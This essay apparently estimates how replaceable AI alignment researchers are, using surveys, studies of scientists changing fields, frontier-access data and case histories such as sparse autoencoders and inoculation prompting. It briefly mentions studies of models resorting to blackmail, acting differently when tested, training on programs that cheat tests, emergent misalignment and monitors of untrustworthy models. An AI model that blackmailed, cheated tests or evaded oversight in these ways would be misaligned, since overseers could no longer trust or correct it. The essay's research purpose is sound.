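Capabilities researchers probably have an advantage in building systems and running experiments. Many of them train large models for a living, while an alignment researcher at a small non-profit may never have done so. Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less than other AI experts about machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones. This is weak evidence, because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. Alignment researchers at AI companies use the same tools as their capabilities colleagues, so the gap there is smaller. The gap may shrink everywhere as AI agents take over more of the engineering.

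Alignment researchers know the safety literature far better. Many of the experts in Field's survey had barely heard of the main safety concepts. But 41% had also never heard of, or had only heard of, Markov random fields, a standard way to model many uncertain quantities that depend on one another, so people can evidently build a career in AI with large gaps in their knowledge. An able researcher could probably read the main papers on one narrow problem in a month, which is a small part of a year-long project. A team with only six weeks would have to spend most of them reading or risk reinventing a known method. Twelve people who each spend a month on a problem may therefore achieve less than one person who spends a year on it.

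Reading helps less with choosing the right question. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from faults in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about far more advanced systems. Capabilities researchers presumably have more practice with the engineering approach, which is good for finding fixes for visible faults but poor for anticipating faults that no system has yet shown.

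Beliefs about AI also affect which questions seem worth asking. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Someone who believes people can always turn a system off has little reason to test whether a model resists being shut down. The gap may exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, rather than because reading it changes their minds. When Field gave participants a short text about AI risk or a related subject, their views hardly changed.

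Alignment researchers have blind spots too. Transformer describes a critique of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The critics fear this research could repeat the failures of ape language studies fifty years ago. A close-knit group that already expects rogue behaviour may read too much into ambiguous evidence. An outsider without that expectation might design a better test of whether the behaviour is real.

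If each of these factors changes the yield of every hour, they multiply. Suppose outsiders run experiments 1.5 times as fast, lose a tenth of their time to catching up, and choose a promising version of the question half as often. With equal access to models, their skill is

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

If capabilities researchers choose a promising version of the question only a twentieth as often, their skill falls to 0.07. But if the estimate of attention already excludes hours spent on unpromising versions, the last factor should be 1 to avoid double counting.

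### Whether research skill carries over

Leech assumed that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment. In favour of this, both kinds of researcher study the same neural networks with much the same methods, and capabilities research has many more senior people. The forum post *the role of academia in ai safety* argues that nobody will solve the problem without academia. It accepts that the main bottleneck may be a shortage of experienced researchers who can mentor others, and suggests defining the subproblems more precisely so that senior people from elsewhere can try them.

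A commenter on Leech's estimate thought outsiders might even be the most likely to make discoveries. In the commenter's view, progress on fundamental questions would come from academics who happened to know the right things, and the engineers who built a system would be the ones to make it safe. The commenter compared this to aviation, where the Wright brothers could have said little about how to make a modern jet safe.

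Shlegeris, by contrast, thought alignment required focused attention and doubted that most academic advisers had good ideas about it. If the hard part is seeing the problem, a supervisor who doesn't see it may steer a student towards work that is easier to publish but doesn't address the problem. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Academic interest has since grown, but two researchers in natural language processing attributed some of it to students who need advisers and funders who need people to fund. A supervisor who enters the field for those reasons may be excellent at running experiments but misjudge which ones matter.

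Under one proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, alignment researchers would create their field's equivalent of ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to compare image-recognition systems. Academics would then build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Someone objected in reply that interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet a disproportionate share of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. This objection is fair for universities but much weaker for capabilities researchers at those companies, who have similar resources.

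Which side is right probably depends on what is missing. Experience in capabilities research should be very useful if others have already stated a problem clearly and only a method is missing. It should be much less useful if nobody has noticed the problem and the missing result is the argument that it exists.

Evidence on scientists who changed subject mostly supports the pessimists. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. The pattern held across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. The data covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). Papers that followed a large move were harder to publish and less likely to be among the 5% most cited. During the pandemic, work on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because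 demand for it was so great, but researchers from distant fields still had less impact than those from closer ones. Something similar could happen if a public AI failure sent many newcomers into alignment at once.

Citations partly reflect how a community receives newcomers, so they are an imperfect measure of skill. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing discipline faced a penalty even in admissions to PhD programmes, before they had much of a reputation. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty. But those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work, so prejudice probably doesn't explain the whole penalty.

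*Become a better you* (2021) found the opposite pattern. The more scientists changed direction, the more citations their later papers received compared with their earlier ones. Some may have moved to fields where papers generally receive more citations, and the comparison would leave out anyone who moved and then stopped publishing. On balance, these studies support a skill value below 1 for people from distant fields and a higher one for people from neighbouring fields.

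### What outsiders did after eminent scientists died

A more direct test is to see who takes over when a field loses a leading researcher. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It defined a subfield for each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, using an algorithm to find other papers on closely related topics. One subfield consisted of work related to a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores.

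Azoulay and colleagues compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with about 31,000 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the subfields so that the original papers had appeared in the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations. To estimate the effect of a death, they took the change in a subfield's output after the death and subtracted the change in the matching subfields over the same period.

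The star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The co-authors had produced only about 11% of the papers, so the increase from everyone else offset the co-authors' decline within five years.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. Few of these people were new to science. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on ideas from elsewhere, and some of their work was very successful. The number of papers in the top 1% for citations by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 38%.

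Newcomers from neighbouring fields can therefore be highly skilled, at least when they choose to come. It is less clear that they would have made the star's discoveries. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so the recovery in output does not show that anyone wrote the papers the star would have written. The newcomers took subfields in new directions, and because their total output did not rise, they were giving up work on other subjects to do so.

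The effect was also larger when the star was especially accomplished. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. If capabilities researchers stay out of an alignment problem because they have never heard of it, or because it does not affect their products, removing a leading alignment researcher will not bring them in.

Biomedicine also differs from alignment in its size and in how easily news reaches outsiders. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom read the same journals and applied to the same public funder. Someone who had never studied yeast could easily learn that a yeast laboratory had lost its director. In alignment, by contrast, only a few people may be working on a small problem, and the people best able to replace them may not know it exists.

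Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive equipment, and outsiders to enter more easily where people work alone or in very small teams. They also leave open whether the findings apply to industry. Alignment includes experiments on very expensive models, theory by individuals and much company research, so none of these expectations covers the whole field.

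### How often safety research needs a frontier model

The expensive equipment in alignment research is a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, according to Transformer. Researchers at the leading companies would have an enormous advantage if safety results usually depended on such models.

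An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 examined how often technical safety results depend on frontier capabilities or access. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three annual reviews of the field. A language model then scored 477 of them on how strongly their central result depended on frontier capabilities or access, and could not score the rest.

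| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result did not depend on experiments with AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Older, smaller or specialized models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The main result needed a frontier model | 2.7% |

Using a frontier model was not enough for a score of 4. For example, a study of models that resorted to blackmail tested leading models but scored 3, because it found the same behaviour in weaker ones.

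Frontier-dependent work made up 6.5% of contributions in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025. The 2025 figure is about five of 268 contributions, so the fall could be partly chance. Still, there is no sign that safety research became more dependent on frontier models, even though the models improved greatly over those years.

The scores are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, though the other five differed by only one point and none involved a score of 4. More seriously, the reviews cannot include unpublished company research, or projects that outsiders never started because they lacked a suitable model. The share of possible results that need frontier access is therefore probably higher than 2.7%.

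Even so, for most results a company researcher's access probably saves time rather than making the discovery possible. Access also varies within companies, and some employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics. Skill is judged relative to a typical alignment researcher, who may work at one of those companies. Capabilities researchers at universities may have worse access than that researcher.

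Access to frontier models matters more for some subjects than others. All 43 works on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability, but 8.9% of those on control and monitoring needed a frontier model. A method for supervising an untrustworthy model is hard to test on a model too weak to evade the method. For results that need a frontier model, the estimate should leave out anyone without access, whether they work on alignment or capabilities.

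The leading companies also produced 52% of the most-cited quarter of the work, compared with 36% of all the work whose origin was known. Better models may explain part of this, as may talent, money or publicity. Company researchers also face publication review, which most academics do not. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review influenced which projects people were willing to start.

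### Plausible values for skill

The ranges below are estimates based on judgment. They are averages for capabilities researchers who would spend time on the problem and have the model access it requires. The last column uses the earlier invented example of 100 specialists and 5,000 outsiders, in which each outsider spends 2% as much time on the problem as a specialist and r is 0.001. Without the outsiders, the chance of finding the result within five years is 39%.

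| Kind of result | Example | Skill | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering method | A cheaper way to make a model resist hostile inputs | 0.5 to 2 | 53% to 78% |
| Empirical finding about model behaviour | Evidence that a model acts differently when it detects a test | 0.2 to 1 | 45% to 63% |
| Conceptual argument | A reason why a training method would reward deception | 0.01 to 0.3 | 40% to 48% |

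The range for engineering methods goes above 1 because capabilities researchers may build and test a method faster than the typical alignment researcher. For empirical findings, they can run the experiments but may not think to run the right one. The top of that range applies when someone has already described the behaviour to look for. Conceptual arguments have the lowest range because engineering helps little with them and most of the work is choosing the question.

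Outsiders would probably also spend less time on conceptual arguments than on engineering methods, which would widen the gap between the rows. A few people, such as mathematicians with the right background, might still have a skill well above 1 on a theoretical problem and need a separate row.

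## Who found past alignment results

The weights suggested so far rest on judgments about incentives, skills and access. We can check them against past discoveries. Outsiders' weight can't be tiny if they often reached safety results before the alignment field did, or large if they almost never did.

### Learning from human preferences

Outsiders had the basic idea first. They were training systems on people's feedback by 2009 and on people's preferences between behaviours by 2014. A team at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper. Its lead author had first written about the approach in 2015 and wanted to build on it to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge. The paper came three years after the 2014 work, but the team knew the earlier research, so it extended the idea rather than rediscovering it.

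The lead author later argued that someone else would definitely have taken this step eventually. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers the author talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. As language models improved, the method became more valuable to companies, so it became increasingly certain that one of them would try it. Imitating good example dialogues was also a substitute that worked nearly as well. On this view, the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would have used the preference method, or something equally good, whatever had happened in 2017.

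A critic replied that companies had strong reasons to build such a system between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, yet none did except OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. DeepMind is an exception, because it had trained a chatbot this way by September 2022. But three of the 2017 paper's six authors had worked at DeepMind, so all three companies had a link to the original team. The critic also thought the head of the ChatGPT team cared about safety and so was not a good example of an outsider.

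Everyone could read the 2017 paper, so other companies' inaction shows slow adoption rather than an inability to find the method. Still, a company that ignores a published method for years would probably not have spent many hours looking for it, which is some evidence that outsiders have a low weight. Most plausibly, outsiders' discovery rate was low until chatbots became products and would then have risen sharply.

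The two sides also disagreed about substitutes for the preference method. Some participants guessed that Microsoft had trained Bing Chat, the chatbot with the threatening alter ego, without that method. The critic took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without preferences did not. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

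Another commenter argued that if others would have built the method anyway, the 2017 work made no difference. The lead author answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. This is right in principle, but the value of a head start depends on what people can do with it. The author had hoped to move on quickly to more ambitious methods, such as debate, but most of these did not work well on models the size of GPT-3 or smaller. The author had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100, so part of the head start brought little benefit.

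The method may also have brought the deadline closer by making chatbots more useful. The critic thought ChatGPT had shortened the time to advanced AI by 8 to 16 weeks, and the lead author thought 1 to 4 weeks. Even 16 weeks makes little difference here. If a deadline is five years away and others would find another result at a rate of 0.1 a year, an extra 16 weeks raises their chance of finding it in time from 39% to 41%.

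### Two communities studying the same models

Interpretability provides better evidence about independent discovery, because two groups worked on it for years with little contact. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how this happened.

Around 2016, researchers in natural language processing began publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language. They started a workshop in 2018 that quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences, and in 2020 their main conference gave the subject its own track. The other community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Olah's group wanted to work out the steps of the model's computation.

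That goal was new in computer vision. But when members of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a subject that others had studied for five years. Many who joined them came from outside natural language processing, or from outside machine learning, and worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the new one existed, and the new community's popular tutorials often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

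Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by how its lead authors entered the subject, not by its methods. This suits an estimate of replaceability, which depends on who found a result. Both researchers have published in the older community, so they have some interest in seeing it credited, but the publication dates they cite are easy to check.

The separation is useful because some people kept looking for results that others had already published. However, most of the older community works in a field close to alignment, so its successes are better evidence about researchers in such fields than about capabilities researchers.

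### Superposition, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a network can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described such neurons in 2017 and named them "polysemantic" in 2020. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in small networks in 2022.

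Much of this had precedents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations in 2012, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a model stores a word with several meanings. A 1989 paper had already discussed how a network could represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Outsiders were one, five or 28 years ahead of Olah's 2017 work, depending on which of these counts as the same result. Olah's group seems to have known about the research on entanglement, though it cited little of it at first, so its rediscovery was not fully independent.

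In 2022, alignment researchers published causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of how a network performs a task. Researchers replace the internal activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs. The explanation passes if the network still performs the task as well. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford had been developing a closely related approach, causal abstraction, since 2020. In that approach, researchers check whether changing part of a network has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of a simpler model. The Stanford group built on theoretical work from 2016 to 2019.

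A related technique, activation patching, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups, including Geiger's, first applied it to neural networks in 2020, again two years earlier.

Researchers undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Anthropic and another group linked to the alignment field applied the method to language models in 2023. The general idea of describing data with a few items from a large set, called dictionary learning, is decades old. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers on sparse encoding in natural language processing from 2018 onwards, so researchers outside the alignment field began about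 five years earlier. But much of that earlier work dealt with representations of single words rather than the inner workings of a large language model.

### The charge of reinvention

In 2023 an interpretability researcher who works on safety accused the safety community of reinventing, reframing or renaming several existing lines of research. The researcher had often heard people advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading the literature. In a survey the researcher had co-written, only 4 of the 21 subsections on interpretability methods drew substantially on the safety community's work.

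The critic gave several examples besides entanglement. Explaining a network as a set of understandable steps resembles program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to match a required behaviour. A 2022 method for telling from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest resembles probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier on that activity. The critic also argued that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data.

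Several readers thought some of these comparisons went too far. One thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for the overlap with program synthesis, and pointed out that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Another argued that deception is fuzzier than a trojan because it depends on how a model reasons and need not change behaviour sharply, so a trojan detector could miss it. This is a good objection for detecting deception, because the part a trojan detector could miss is what matters for safety.

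A dispute about causality ended similarly. A commenter who agreed with the critic seemed to suggest that academic work had already covered an alignment researcher's new theory of cause and effect. When someone asked exactly what overlapped, the commenter said that the theories shared only the question behind them.

Another reader defended reframing as valuable in itself. This view has some support, since Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular and list 11 follow-ups in 2024 to Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. A new name or a striking demonstration can thus bring in people whom the older papers did not reach, even if the underlying idea is the same. The charge of reinvention is most convincing for activation patching, where the technique was the same, and less convincing where the work shared only a general problem.

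### Inoculation prompting

More recently, several groups arrived at inoculation prompting in 2025. Training can teach a model bad habits along with useful skills. For example, the training data may include programs that cheat by passing a particular test without solving the problem. Researchers using this technique add an instruction to each example that explicitly asks for cheating, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model learns less from the cheating itself because the instruction already explains it.

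Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on cheating programs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before.

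Both groups belonged to the alignment field. Most of Tan's co-authors worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization concerned with severe risks from AI, and one was at the UK AI Security Institute. Wichers and colleagues did their research in an Anthropic fellowship programme. According to *Inoculation prompting*, a joint announcement of the two papers, the groups learned about each other's work too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a name and a shared release date. We therefore can't tell from that date which group was ahead or by how much.

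Other discoveries around that time were less independent than they seem. A third paper applied the idea to reinforcement learning, but three of its authors had also worked on the Wichers paper. A fourth group, which also shared an author with the Wichers paper, pushed a model's internal activity towards a bad trait during training so that the model would not need to learn it. Tan and one of his co-authors had earlier helped to discover emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. That work contained a strong clue, since training a model to write insecure code did not have this effect if the prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Only two of these groups were clearly separate, and both could read about the clue.

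Neither paper names anyone outside the safety field who found the same technique. The nearest outside precedent is a method from 2019, in which researchers trained a language model on labelled text and then chose a label to control its output. Wichers and colleagues point out that such methods need labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, while inoculation prompting needs only a description of the bad behaviour.

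Outsiders could have run the experiments, which used models that anyone could download or pay to train. They also had a motive, since a coding assistant is worse if it writes programs that cheat. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, a paper from November 2026, reports that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but also cites evidence that the technique gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that few capabilities researchers were looking for this kind of solution, though a company could also have found it earlier and kept it private.

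Whether to count researchers outside the alignment field hardly matters when considering one of the two groups alone. If Tan's group had never started, Wichers's would have published at about the same time. Suppose the rest of the alignment field would have found the technique at an average rate of two discoveries a year. The chance of a discovery within a year would then be 86%, and including outsiders who doubled the rate would raise it only to 98%.

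### How to infer a weight

Cases like these can be turned into a weight by counting who was first. Suppose there are A alignment researchers, each with a weight of 1, and B outsiders, each with a weight of w. The alignment field finds a typical result at a rate of rA and outsiders find it at a rate of rBw. If both groups start together, the ratio of results that outsiders find first to results that the alignment field finds first should be about Bw/A. If outsiders were first for k of n results, then

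k/(n − k) ≈ Bw/A

and so

w ≈ [k/(n − k)] × (A/B)

The rate r cancels out, so we don't need to know how hard the results were. If 60,000 outsiders found half of them first and 600 alignment researchers found the other half, the weight is 1 × 600/60,000, or 1%.

For the five cases, the answer depends on whether the earlier work counts as the same result.

| Result | Earlier outside work | Alignment work | Gap | What the outside work lacked |
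|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning, 2014 | 2017 | 3 years | Success on complex tasks |
| Superposition | Entanglement, 2012 | 2017 | 5 years | Detailed study of individual neurons |
| Causal scrubbing | Causal abstraction, 2020 | 2022 | 2 years | Little, for testing explanations |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse encoding of language, 2018 | 2023 | 5 years | Mostly, use inside large language models |
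| Inoculation prompting | Training with labels, 2019 | 2025 | 6 years | A way to work without labelled examples |

Outsiders were first in all five cases with broad descriptions, which makes the formula divide by zero, and in none with narrow ones, which makes their weight zero. A common correction for small samples adds half a case to each count. For the same history, the weight is then 11% with broad descriptions and 0.09% with narrow ones, which is more than a hundredfold difference.

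A better test is whether the earlier work would have served the same purpose for safety. Causal abstraction probably would have, and entanglement arguably would have too. If the other three results are credited to the alignment field, outsiders found two of the five, and their weight is 0.67%. Crediting sparse autoencoders to outsiders is also defensible, and raises their weight to 1.5%.

Even if everyone agreed on the classification, five results would be too few to estimate the outside share precisely. With two of the five coming from outside, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 5% to 85%, which corresponds to a weight between 0.06% and 5.8%.

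The formula also works for each outside population separately, which is better than treating all outsiders alike. Causal abstraction came from researchers in neighbouring subjects, while Bengio's group worked on making neural networks learn better. That is one discovery for each population, against three for the alignment field. With the earlier estimates of 7,900 neighbours and 40,500 other machine-learning researchers, a neighbour's weight is (1/3) × (600/7,900), or 2.5%, and another machine-learning researcher's is about 0.5%. One discovery each is very weak evidence, but the higher weight for neighbours agrees with the studies of scientists who changed subject.

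### Biases in the record

How these five cases became known affects the count. Three come from interpretability, where critics were already complaining about reinvention, so outsiders were bound to do well. A fairer list would include induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and help predict that the word that followed it then will follow again. Researchers at Anthropic discovered them by studying how pairs of components work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this work as an advance on earlier studies of single components, and it excited the older community. Adding induction heads to the alignment field's side would lower the outsiders' weight from 0.67% to 0.5%.

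The opposite bias arises because the list starts from results that the alignment field made famous. If outsiders invented a useful method and alignment researchers adopted it under its old name, as happened with adversarial training, nobody would think of it as reinvention. Adding four such results would give outsiders six of nine, for a weight of 2%. The best remedy is to choose a list of useful safety methods before looking up who found them. That list should also cover AI control and theory for much more advanced systems, where capabilities researchers have less reason to look and the five cases provide no evidence.

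The formula assumes that everyone started searching at the same time, but outsiders often had a long head start. Hardly anyone worked on alignment in 2012, when Bengio's group wrote about entanglement, and nobody in the present field could have preceded a paper from 1989. Comparing researcher-years instead of headcounts partly corrects for this. If outsiders found half of the results but had searched for twice as long, their weight is 0.5% rather than 1%.

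Using today's headcounts for old discoveries causes a similar error. Safety papers made up 0.3% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. If we treat those as the shares of researchers who work on safety, and assume outsiders found half of the results, an outsider's weight is about 0.3% of a safety researcher's with the 2019 figures and about 9% with the 2026 figures. The estimate should use, for each discovery, the headcounts from the years when people were looking for it.

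Shared ideas can make discoveries look more independent than they are. The groups behind inoculation prompting had co-authors in common and shared a clue published earlier in the year. Without the paper containing that clue, both of the main groups might have missed the technique, so counting them as two separate successes would exaggerate how likely someone else was to find it in that case. If only one group had been absent, the clue would still have been available, so the second group's success is good evidence that someone else would have found the technique.

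People stop looking for a result once someone has published it, so the record looks the same whether an outsider would have found it six months or twenty years later. This does not bias the count of who was first, but it removes most of the evidence about how much longer an outsider would have taken. The interpretability cases are valuable because the two communities read so little of each other's work, but they mainly show that alignment researchers could find what outsiders already had. They provide less evidence about whether outsiders could find what alignment researchers had, which we need to know to estimate how replaceable an alignment researcher is.

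Results with only one finder are especially hard to interpret. On the forum LessWrong, someone asked for examples of discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. Many of the suggestions failed on closer inspection. One person asked language models for candidates and had to delete many because several people had made the discovery independently. Another commenter quoted Einstein's view that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905. General relativity seemed a better candidate, because the only people who came close had arguably been following Einstein's work.

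One suggestion from the alignment field was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The person who suggested it had read the related work on betting and on combining expert predictions, and concluded that nobody else was close to finding it. That may well be right, but few people could check it, and nobody has had a reason to rediscover the method since it was published.

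A discovery can be hard to replace even if its application is easy to replace. Few people were studying how jellyfish glow when a researcher discovered green fluorescent protein. Once biologists wanted a visible marker for living cells, several laboratories tried the protein at about the same time. Inoculation prompting may have a similar history. Perhaps two groups could develop the technique within months of each other only because someone had already noticed that asking for insecure code kept a model from becoming misaligned.

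## Calculating replaceability under different definitions

The past discoveries are consistent with an outsider's weight between about 0.06% and 5.8%. The example below shows how much this uncertainty matters. Its numbers are illustrative, although the headcounts are close to the real ones.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a safety result is missing, and the 600 people in the alignment field would take five years on average to find it if nobody else looked. Their discovery rate is 1/5, or 0.2 a year, so the rate for one typical alignment researcher, r, is 0.2/600, or 1/3,000. Developers need the result within two years. The chance that the field finds it by then is

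1 − exp(−0.2 × 2) = 33%

If each has a weight of 1%, 60,000 capabilities researchers add 600 effective searchers and double the total to 1,200. The rate rises to 1,200/3,000, or 0.4 a year, and the chance rises to 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55%. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Weight of each capabilities researcher | Effective searchers | Rate per year | Chance within 2 years | Expected delay |
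|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (alignment field only) | 600 | 0.2 | 33% | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 660 | 0.22 | 36% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.4 | 55% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 6,600 | 2.2 | 99% | 0.45 years |

The formula multiplies headcount by weight, so doubling either has the same effect. The weight matters more because it is much less certain. Estimates of the number of capabilities researchers could reasonably range from 30,000 to 120,000, which changes the chance from 45% to 70% at a weight of 1%. Moving the weight from 0.1% to 10% changes the chance from 36% to 99%. It is therefore usually more useful to improve the estimate of the weight, for example by asking capabilities researchers how many hours they would have spent on the problem.

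### Averaging over uncertain weights

Suppose the three weights in the table are equally likely. The overall chance is the average of the three chances:

(36% + 55% + 99%) / 3 = 63%

The chance of success should be calculated separately for each candidate weight and then averaged, because the weight has only one true value and the average weight, 3.7%, isn't one of the candidates. Averaging the weights first gives 2,820 effective searchers, a rate of 0.94 a year and a chance of 85%, which is too high. If the true weight is 10%, success is almost certain and most of the searchers are superfluous. Averaging the weights counts those superfluous searchers in the cases where the weight is 0.1% or 1%, in which they don't exist.

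The same mistake makes the expected delay too short. The three delays average 2.5 years, but calculating the delay from the average weight gives 1.1 years. Using the middle weight of 1% avoids exaggerating the chance, but in this example it underestimates it at 55%.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes an extreme case of the problem. The paradox is that we see no alien civilizations even though there are so many stars. In one toy calculation, the probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the probability is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the chance that it has none rises to 21%, because several factors may be low together.

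An outsider's weight is also a product of uncertain factors, so using a single best guess for each factor hides the possibility that several are low.

The time a problem went unsolved can narrow the range. Suppose the problem was well known for a year before anyone solved it, and capabilities researchers had as much reason to work on it then as they would later. The chance that everyone would fail for that long was 11% with a weight of 10% and 80% with a weight of 0.1%. After a year of failure, the probabilities of the three weights change from a third each to 51% for 0.1%, 42% for 1% and 7% for 10%. The chance that someone else would succeed in the next two years falls from 63% to 48%.

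### Results of unknown difficulty

So far we have treated the alignment field's average of five years as known. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post that applies the same model to mathematical proofs, explains that this requires all theorems to be equally hard and not to become easier to prove over time. The post calls the model's assumptions debatable.

Some data seem to support a constant rate. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal measured how long notable conjectures stayed open and found a close fit to a constant rate with a half-life of 117 years. But the conjectures came from Wikipedia, which may favour hard ones. The fit also doesn't show that the conjectures were equally hard. If their difficulty varied, mathematicians would solve the easy ones first and the rate would then fall, but growth in the number of mathematicians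 could have hidden the decline.

Counts of multiple discoveries suggest that rates differ greatly between discoveries. Simonton found that a Poisson distribution fitted the historical lists well, but Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that in four datasets, including Merton's and Simonton's, a few discoveries had many more finders than a single shared rate would produce. Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data, like the older lists, leave out discoveries that nobody made.

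*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers an alternative for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. It assumes that nobody solves the problem until total effort reaches some threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units of effort is then

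ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Limits of 120 and 120,000 researcher-years allow a comparison with the constant-rate model. The alignment field supplies 1,200 researcher-years in two years, so its chance is ln(10)/ln(1,000), again 33%.

| Weight of each capabilities researcher | Researcher-years in 2 years | Chance at a constant rate | Chance if difficulty is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 33% | 33% |
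| 0.1% | 1,320 | 36% | 35% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 55% | 43% |
| 10% | 13,200 | 99% | 68% |

Each doubling of effort adds only ten percentage points to the chance of success, because the problem may be so hard that twice the effort is still far too little. Counting capabilities researchers therefore matters less than it did in the first calculation. Counting them at a weight of 10% increases the total effort elevenfold but still leaves a 32% chance that everyone fails.

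The limits are guesses, but a poor guess has a limited effect on the results. If the upper limit were ten times higher, the field's own chance would fall from 33% to 25%, and the chance with outsiders weighted at 10% would fall from 68% to 51%. The effect is limited because the upper limit enters the calculation only through a logarithm, as Cotton-Barratt explains in a follow-up essay on the value of research.

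### Searchers who fail together

Even if the difficulty is known, researchers may all try the same things. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) works out a small example exactly. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers receives a clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they each follow their own clue, at least one of them finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the most likely box, each searcher is more likely to be right, but the group finds the prize only 38% of the time, about as often as two independent searchers would. Eight searchers opening different boxes without clues would find it 50% of the time.

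Shared ideas have a milder form of this effect on real fields, where researchers don't all open the same box. Sharing information isn't harmful in itself. In Nakajima's example, a coordinator who used the pooled clues to send the eight searchers to different boxes would succeed 86% of the time.

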